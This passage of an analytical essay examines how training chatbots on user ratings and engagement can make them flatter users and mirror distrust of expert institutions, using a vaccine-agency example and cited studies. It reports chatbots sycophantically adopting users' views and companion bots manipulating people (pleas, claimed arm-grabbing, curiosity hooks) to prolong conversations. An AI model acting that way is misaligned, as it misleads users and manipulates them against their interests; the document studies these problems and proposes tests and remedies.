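On a feed, a paediatrician who sees an attack on a health agency can post a rebuttal that other readers will see, although replying may also raise the attack's rank. In a private chatbot conversation, only the user sees the attack. This weakens the incentive to dismiss experts, because there is no crowd to reward it, but it also means that no critics can respond.

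Because a chatbot can adapt its answer to each user, its dismissal of experts is also harder to detect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) warns that asking a model a question in only one form mixes up the model's usual leaning with its accommodation of whoever it takes the user to be. An auditor who asks about an agency in neutral language might get an answer defending it every time, while users who distrust the agency get an answer dismissing it.

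### No creators, and slower learning

A doctor who gains followers on social media by attacking the health agency has a reason to attack it again. This incentive is absent for a chatbot, which has no followers to gain and no rival accounts that grow or shrink according to how sharply they criticise experts. This may be the largest difference between feeds and chatbots, since much of the harm that critics see in feeds comes from what people learn to post.

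Creators can still influence chatbots indirectly, because chatbots learn from text that people wrote for ranked feeds. Some people already try to steer models by manipulating training data, according to an essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute. But a creator who does this can't see which answers changed or how users reacted to them, so the feedback is much weaker than a reply count.

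The essay also points out that companies update leading language models infrequently because training them is expensive, whereas the models that match posts to users are cheaper and can change much faster. A feed could therefore respond to a new controversy about vaccines long before a chatbot's training did. The gap is narrower for some chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight new versions of them between August 2024 and April 2025.

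### Answers that nobody has posted

A feed can promote only what someone has already written, while a chatbot can write an attack on experts that fits one parent's suspicions better than any post would. A chatbot can also write an answer that both groups like, so it is unrealistic for the example to allow only two answers.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much approval chatbot answers lose by being balanced instead of taking the user's side. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated chatbot answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. On average, the balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers that took the rater's side, and their approval differed by less than 5% between the two sides.

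Suppose a balanced answer about the agency scores 0.1 lower with each group than the answer that group prefers. It gets 0.5 from trusting users and 0.6 from distrusting ones, for an average of 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53. That is better than giving everyone the defending answer (0.48) but worse than mirroring (0.63). The advantage of mirroring over the best single answer falls from 0.15 to 0.10.

Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. The vaccine question is factual, so a paragraph for each side would mislead the parent. A sympathetic defence of the schedule might appeal to both groups instead, but the study can't show whether it would. The raters were also judging replies to other people's questions, so they may have minded disagreement less than someone asking about their own child.

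### Accuracy as a competing reward

Developers can use other rewards to outweigh the approval that distrusting users give to an answer that undercuts experts. In a weighted sum of rewards like the earlier one, suppose the answer that defends experts leads by 0.5 on the main reward, which includes accuracy. Distrusting users' approval favours the undercutting answer by 0.5, so that answer wins with them only if approval has a weight above 1. It never wins with trusting users, because it does worse on both rewards. An accuracy reward therefore matters most for the minority who would approve of the undercutting answer.

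A reward for accuracy can't settle a question of values, which could explain why GPT mirrored users on abortion but not on climate change in Timoneda's test. The reward might also fail to prevent mirroring on a scientific question if the developer's graders didn't know the answer.

Training a chatbot on several rewards doesn't guarantee that accuracy is an important one. For Meta's character chatbots, the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether users would press thumbs-up or keep writing played a smaller part. Nie and colleagues did test general knowledge, and the last version before the public launch scored 79.5%, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it was built on. They call this loss modest. A company selling medical advice would presumably find it less acceptable than one selling conversation with fictional characters.

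### Who leaves the ratings

So far, the example has assumed that both groups rate answers equally often. Suppose instead that distrusting users rate k times as often as trusting ones. Their part of each sum is then multiplied by k:

defending = 0.42 + 0.06k

undercutting = 0.21 + 0.21k

Dividing both sums by 0.7 + 0.3k gives the averages, so the answer with the larger sum also has the higher average. The undercutting answer has the higher average when 0.15k is greater than 0.21, that is, when k is greater than 1.4. At k = 1.4, distrusting users are 30% of the users but supply 37.5% of the ratings (0.42 out of 1.12).

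A difference of that size is plausible because users rate so few answers. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google programmers using a coding chatbot gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If trusting users rated 0.6% of answers about the health agency and distrusting users rated 0.85%, training would favor the answer that undercuts the agency.

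It is unknown whether people who distrust institutions rate chatbot answers more often than others do. Programmers' ratings of code are not evidence on this question, and none of the studies of ratings described here recorded how much the raters trusted institutions. People who distrust health agencies may feel more strongly about answers that mention those agencies, and so rate those answers more often. But they may also distrust AI companies and see no point in sending feedback.

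There is better evidence that dissatisfied people give more feedback. In the messages that Nam and colleagues analysed, about 7% of turns expressed negative feelings and 1% positive ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found little positive feedback in two public collections of conversations, and frequent negative feedback in users' later messages. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates dissatisfied users who are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, but that figure is an assumption.

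This imbalance wouldn't by itself make the undercutting answer win. If users in both groups are ten times as likely to rate an answer they dislike, the share of ratings that are positive is:

defending = 0.48 / (0.48 + 10 × 0.52) = 8.5%

undercutting = 0.42 / (0.42 + 10 × 0.58) = 6.8%

Answers that defend institutional experts and answers that undercut them would both get very poor ratings, but the defending answers would still rate higher. Users who distrust experts would complain a lot about defending answers, but users who trust experts would complain just as readily about undercutting ones. Undercutting answers would rate higher only if distrusting users were more likely to leave ratings for some reason other than disliking the answer.

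The timing of ratings also matters. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a reply that asked them to clarify something, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A chatbot that first asked the parent what worried them about the schedule might therefore get less approval than one that immediately gave a firm verdict, whether for or against the agency.

### How much a chatbot needs to know about the user

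Mirroring needs some idea of which group a user belongs to, but it doesn't need much. Let p be the chance that a particular user distrusts the agency. Choosing the undercutting answer gains 0.5 in approval if the user does distrust it and loses 0.3 if not, so it pays when:

0.5 × p > 0.3 × (1 − p)

The undercutting answer earns more approval on average when p is greater than 37.5%. For a user the chatbot knows nothing about, p is 30%, so a weak clue is enough. If 14% of distrusting users and 10% of trusting users mention "doing my own research", the share of people using the phrase who distrust the agency is 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.07) = 37.5%, exactly the threshold. Any stronger clue would raise p above it.

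A chatbot that chose answers this way would often misjudge the user's views. Just above the threshold, more than 60% of the people who got the undercutting answer would already trust the agency. Guessing users' views from weak clues and mirroring them would therefore spread attacks on the agency well beyond the people who already believe them.

Commercial chatbots often have stronger clues about a user than a single phrase. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave several models either a record of each student's conversations or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for personal advice. With the memory profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change,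 so memory doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more agreeable.

The political part of the study is closer to mirroring. The students rated how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The ratings rose only when the model could infer those views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. According to the students, GPT-4.1 Mini understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The rise in ratings is a moderate shift in emphasis, much smaller than the switch between opposite answers in the example.

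*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, which retain users' opinions between conversations. The researchers didn't state their personas' political orientation, but ChatGPT's answers still tended to match the politics it could infer. Jain and colleagues note that some products use more than past conversations. Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and the Meta AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's chatbot could therefore get a clue about a parent's views from their arguments with vaccine posts on Facebook, though it might easily mistake angry replies for interest.

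Some models infer users' views from their identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave more liberal answers to politically charged factual questions when the user was Hispanic, female or non-binary than when the user was white or male. Both gave more conservative answers to Black users than to white users. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so the models either mirrored Black users' views inaccurately or showed some other kind of bias.

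A profile also matters less as a conversation goes on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that short user profiles had a little over half their usual effect when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the question.

These experiments show that chatbots can mirror users, but not that training on approval causes the mirroring, because none of them compared a model trained on ratings with one that wasn't. The evidence that training can cause it comes from simulated users, including the work by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to single out 2% of them.

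### When the company rewards long conversations

Suppose a company favours answers that keep users writing, as Chai did. It gives one point for approval and one for a further message, and 40% of offended users write back to object. Users may also write back for other reasons, but these don't affect the comparison if they are equally common after both answers. Without these, the scores are the same as in the feed, 0.70 for the undercutting answer and 0.60 for the defending one.

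Mirroring now scores only 0.63, because it offends nobody and so gets no points for angry replies. The highest-scoring policy is to attack the agency to everyone, including people who trust it. Critics see this same incentive in feeds, and a chatbot company could produce it without creators, public posts or reply counts.

People do write more when a chatbot annoys them, according to De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. What the chatbot said next varied at random:

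| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user, on average | Further time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea not to leave because it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| A claim to have grabbed the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all the manipulative replies, but not the extra time. A company that counted messages would therefore reward provocation more than one that counted minutes. Enjoyment explained none of the increase, and three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

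The hint kept people longest, so curiosity had a larger effect than anger in this experiment. An answer that undercuts experts could easily use curiosity too, for instance by offering to reveal what the agency doesn't tell parents. This is speculation, because the conversations weren't about experts and saying goodbye to a companion chatbot is an unusual moment.

Meta's character chatbots provide some evidence against the prediction that chatbots selected for engagement will become more abrasive because provocation is the easiest way to engage users. Nie and colleagues chose versions partly by how much they increased engagement, and active users engaged up to 19.4% more. From the first version to the fifteenth, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. But annotators' preferences guided most of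 the training, and annotators may have marked down rude replies that would have kept users writing.

Nie and colleagues also tried predicting whether a user would write again within ten minutes. They concluded that a chatbot could too easily exploit this prediction, or the one for thumbs-up, if it served as a direct reward in the last stage of training, so they used both only to help select example replies.

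Rewarding return visits pushes a chatbot differently from rewarding long sessions. In the logs that Nam and colleagues studied, conversations in which programmers sounded negative lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Difficult problems may have caused both the frustration and the length. But programmers who sounded more positive were slightly more likely to use the chatbot again in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15). De Freitas and colleagues likewise found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app.

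If a chatbot argues with a user about the health agency, the session may run longer, but the user may not come back. The argument may therefore benefit a company that rewards session length and hurt one that rewards return visits. If people return mainly to chatbots whose answers they approve of, rewarding return visits would favour mirroring users' views, just as rewarding high ratings does.

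## Can developers use user feedback without rewarding contempt for experts?

Developers can probably use user feedback without rewarding contempt for experts if they test for contempt directly and give accuracy priority over approval. But researchers have mostly studied remedies for sycophancy, and the studies described here didn't check whether those remedies change how a chatbot talks about experts. Training small models to resist pressure from users also often made them worse at correcting their own mistakes when given good evidence.

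### A test for contempt

A useful test would ask a chatbot each question in three ways, as a user who trusts the institution, as one who distrusts it and as one who gives no hint. Graders would then score every answer separately for:

- accuracy, meaning whether the answer fits the evidence;
- agreement with the user, perhaps on the scale from 0 to 6 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used;
- unsupported remarks that the institution generally lacks competence, honesty, goodwill or openness.

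Only the last score would separate the agreeing answer about vaccines from the distrusting one.

Developers would run the test on the same model before and after approval training, and on a copy given the same amount of training without the ratings. Suppose that after approval training, attacks on the agency rise from 1% to 2% of answers for the neutral user and from 2% to 9% for the distrusting user, but stay at 1% for the trusting user. The neutral user's result shows a general shift against the agency of 1 percentage point, while the gap between the distrusting and trusting users has widened by 7 points. If the copy trained without ratings shows the same 1-point rise for the neutral user, approval probably didn't cause that rise.

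The test also needs cases in which the institution is wrong, or a chatbot could pass by defending it every time.

| Case | Good answer | Too deferential | Contemptuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency is right and the user has only a hunch | Explains the evidence for the advice | Claims that the agency is never wrong | Accuses the agency of working for drug companies |
| The agency is wrong and the user cites two sound studies | Corrects the claim | Repeats the agency's figure | Claims that the studies prove the agency lies |
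| Medical bodies disagree | Gives each body's reasons | Presents one body's view as settled | Dismisses all of them |
| The agency hid a safety report | Describes what it hid | Leaves this out | Tells the user to ignore everything it publishes |

In the last case, a good answer does criticise the agency's honesty, so graders would have to check whether the evidence supports each criticism and whether the answer extends it beyond what the evidence covers.

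Hindsight can make this test unfair. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that researchers should judge a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. A chatbot that repeated the agency's figure the month before better studies appeared made no mistake. Test writers should put the evidence into the conversation instead of relying on what people learned later.

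Developers should also vary who presents the evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, showed four small open models a note that contradicted a wrong answer they had given. The models corrected themselves 7 to 15 percentage points less often when the note began "I think" than when the researchers called it a reference note. A chatbot might likewise be less likely to accept a correction from a parent who has found a real error in the agency's advice.

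Developers will probably use language models as graders, and different models can judge fairness differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude gave such pairs lower scores. Graders might likewise differ on whether "people have different views of the agency" is neutral or evasive. People who trust the institution and people who don't should both check a sample of the scores.

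### Less weight and better pairs

The simplest remedy is to limit how much ratings count. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the lower weight reduced helpfulness much less than the higher one did. But a fixed limit can fail if some other change weakens the main reward, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

A developer could instead use ratings only to choose between answers with nearly equal scores on the main reward. In the earlier vaccine example, the answer that corrected the parent scored 0.8 on that reward and the one that agreed scored 0.6. If only answers within 0.05 of the best score are eligible, the agreeing answer is excluded no matter how much parents like it. The developer would then use ratings to choose between a blunt correction and a kind one, and users' tastes are a good guide to that. But like any reward for accuracy, this method wouldn't help when the graders don't know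 the answer or the question is about values.

Developers can also change the preference data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair agreeing with the user and the other challenging them. In 800 pairs the user is right, and voters pick the agreeing answer 75% of the time. In the other 200 the user is wrong, and voters split evenly. The agreeing answers get 600 + 100 = 700 votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones would learn to score agreement about 0.85 points higher.

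If right and wrong claims were equally common, agreement would win 62.5% of votes and its lead would fall to 0.51 points. If experts also rejudged the pairs with wrong claims and chose the challenging answer 75% of the time, agreement would win half of all votes. Agreement alone would then earn no reward, and the reward model could predict the votes only by learning when users are right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader already labels claims as valid, invalid or contested, so a developer could audit its data this way with fairly little work. But if auditors mark every criticism of a health agency as invalid, training on the rebalanced data will make the chatbot defer to the agency.

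### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Ma and colleagues trained their four models on roughly this kind of data. Some pairs rewarded a model for keeping a correct answer when the user pushed back without giving a reason. Others rewarded it for correcting a wrong answer when it received evidence. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's results on a set of fact-checking questions, in percentage points.

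| Training pairs | Gives in to bare pressure | Corrects itself after a reference note | Corrects itself when the user offers the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

After learning only to resist pressure, the model lost most of its ability to correct itself when given a reference note. Before training, it had corrected itself after about 80% of these notes on questions of this type. Training on both kinds of pair avoided the loss here, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, it failed to improve both behaviours together.

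Ma and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In each model, the parts that contributed most to giving in overlapped heavily with those that contributed most to accepting evidence, so training that weakens one is likely to weaken the other. Their notes always supported the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would tell a sound vaccine study from a dubious one. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

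Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in four commercial models. They added to each multiple-choice question a claim that contradicted the model's usual answer. Half of these claims were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would score far better on a sycophancy test, but it usually ignored the trustworthy source too. Instructions not to defer to users lowered the adoption of claims from both users and trustworthy sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87).

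The models also deferred about as much when the researchers told them that only a factual grader, not the user, would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues infer that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, and that approval-seeking explains less of the deference than people assume. Approval training may still have caused the deference by teaching the models to give users' claims that much weight.

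### Who rates, and what the company asks

A company could correct for users who leave more than their share of ratings. In the earlier example, people who distrusted the agency were 30% of users but supplied 37.5% of ratings. Weighting each of their ratings by 0.8, and everyone else's by 1.12, would bring their share back to 30%. The company would need to know who distrusts the agency, so it would probably have to recruit a panel and ask.

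Ratings from a representative sample of people would still reward attacks on the agency where most people distrust it, and a reward model could still learn to favour answers that echo sceptical users' views.

OpenAI has consulted the public about its rules for how models should behave. In February 2025 it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour, and acknowledged that the sample wasn't yet broadly representative. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) attribute several changes to the rules in September 2025 to public input. Consultation gives people time to consider a general principle, which a thumbs-up doesn't, but it doesn't directly change what the thumbs-up rewards.

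Hall and Hart's study of validating and challenging chatbots suggests that asking users for a more considered judgement might help. A company could ask the parent whether the advice was useful a week later, when they might have spoken to a paediatrician. But few people would reply, and when Milli and colleagues re-sorted feeds by users' stated preferences, they found that this doesn't necessarily reduce attacks on opponents.

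### Answers that opponents both accept

Bridging-based ranking promotes content that people who usually disagree both approve of. In Stafford's *The better algorithms of our nature*, the examples are Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, and pol.is, a platform for finding consensus on policy. The method uses a statistical model to predict who will like what, then discounts the likes that people's politics would predict. In a simple version:

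predicted approval = user's generosity + answer's broad appeal + (user's leaning × answer's leaning)

The system ranks answers only by broad appeal. If trusting users have a leaning of +1 and distrusting users −1, and both are equally generous, an answer's broad appeal is the average of the two groups' approval. The table applies this to the invented approval figures for answers about the health agency, and adds a sympathetic defence of the vaccine schedule that both groups like fairly well.

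| Answer | Trusting users | Distrusting users | Broad appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Undercutting | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Sympathetic defence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The sympathetic defence ranks first. Without it, the undercutting answer would win even if 70% of users trusted the agency, because this method gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. The undercutting answer would still win, by 0.3 to 0.2, if the developer ranked answers by the approval of whichever group liked them less. Bridging can therefore reward contempt when sceptics feel more strongly than everyone else. On factual questions, a developer would have to remove inaccurate answers before ranking the rest.

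Chatbots also present a practical difficulty because usually only one person sees each answer, whereas many people rate the same Community Note. The developer would therefore need to show the same answers to a mixed panel or predict how each group would rate them.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) suggests that it is feasible to predict which statements people with different views will accept. The researchers trained a language model to write such statements, using a reward model that learned from 10,434 pairs of ratings, far fewer than the million replies Meta used to predict hearts. But people can agree on a false statement, so the method suits policy questions better than questions about vaccine safety.

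Stafford adds that groups can manipulate bridging systems, though this is harder. He cites an investigation suggesting that a handful of users coordinated to keep Community Notes off posts from the UK Conservative Party's accounts.

### Blocking a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader set of tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow its published rules.

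An average score can hide failures on particular subjects. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude included sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A company that blocked only models with an overall rate above 10% would have released this one. Developers should therefore set separate limits for health, courts, official statistics and news.

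The choice of test also matters because one of the harmful chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained looked less sycophantic than the original on a common test.

Companies also correct chatbots after release, sometimes only for certain users. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-6 on 29 October to reduce overly flattering language for people on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. A chatbot can stop flattering users and still adopt their opinion of the health agency, so developers would still need to test for that separately.

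### Would this protect institutions from criticism?

A company that penalises contempt for experts may also discourage criticism of them. The easiest way for a chatbot to pass a test for contempt is never to mention an institution's failures. Institutions don't always find their own mistakes, so outsiders need to be able to point them out. If hundreds of millions of people get the same cautious answer, public debate could narrow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to behave, contains a similar concern about AI making people's views more alike.

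Shapira and colleagues' results give this objection some support. All four commercial models abandoned correct answers more often when a seemingly credible source backed a wrong one than when the user did. Results from a lookup tool were particularly influential. If the agency's website has an error, a chatbot that looks up the answer may well repeat it.

The main reply is that a chatbot can report disagreements and past errors without encouraging general distrust. It could tell the parent that the agency has overstated how long one vaccine's protection lasts, but that the agency's advice on spacing rests on separate evidence that other medical bodies have checked. The parent could then doubt the claim about protection and still have a reason to accept the advice on spacing. A chatbot that only defended the agency would lose credibility once the parent found the error elsewhere.

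This works less well when an institution has failed repeatedly. If the agency had hidden unfavourable results several times, it would be fair to advise caution about its safety claims. Models can take a record into account to some extent, since the ones Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. But someone at the company would still have to decide how bad a record must be before a general warning is fair, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

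### What the developers' rules ask for

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should avoid both empty validation and vague answers meant to placate people. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Under these rules, Claude could give the parent the disputing answer, which corrects one of the agency's claims, but not the agreeing or distrusting answers.

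OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a structure based on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include being honest about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and helping people understand and choose for themselves. The new version also gives guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. This could affect mirroring, because a model might use a remembered complaint about the agency to explain the evidence more helpfully or to tell the parent what they want to hear.

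Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model fails to use its abilities where people most need them if it "optimizes for immediate approval." The passage also warns that a model should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. It should instead raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, then leave the decision to the user. For the parent, that would mean explaining the risk of delay without treating the choice as the chatbot's or the agency's.

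In October 2025, OpenAI added examples of acknowledging the feelings of users with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing those beliefs. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. These passages would discourage models from simply agreeing with the user, but they are less specific than Anthropic's guidance about what to do when official bodies are wrong.

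OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to decide which time on site is beneficial and doesn't rule out training on thumbs-up ratings.
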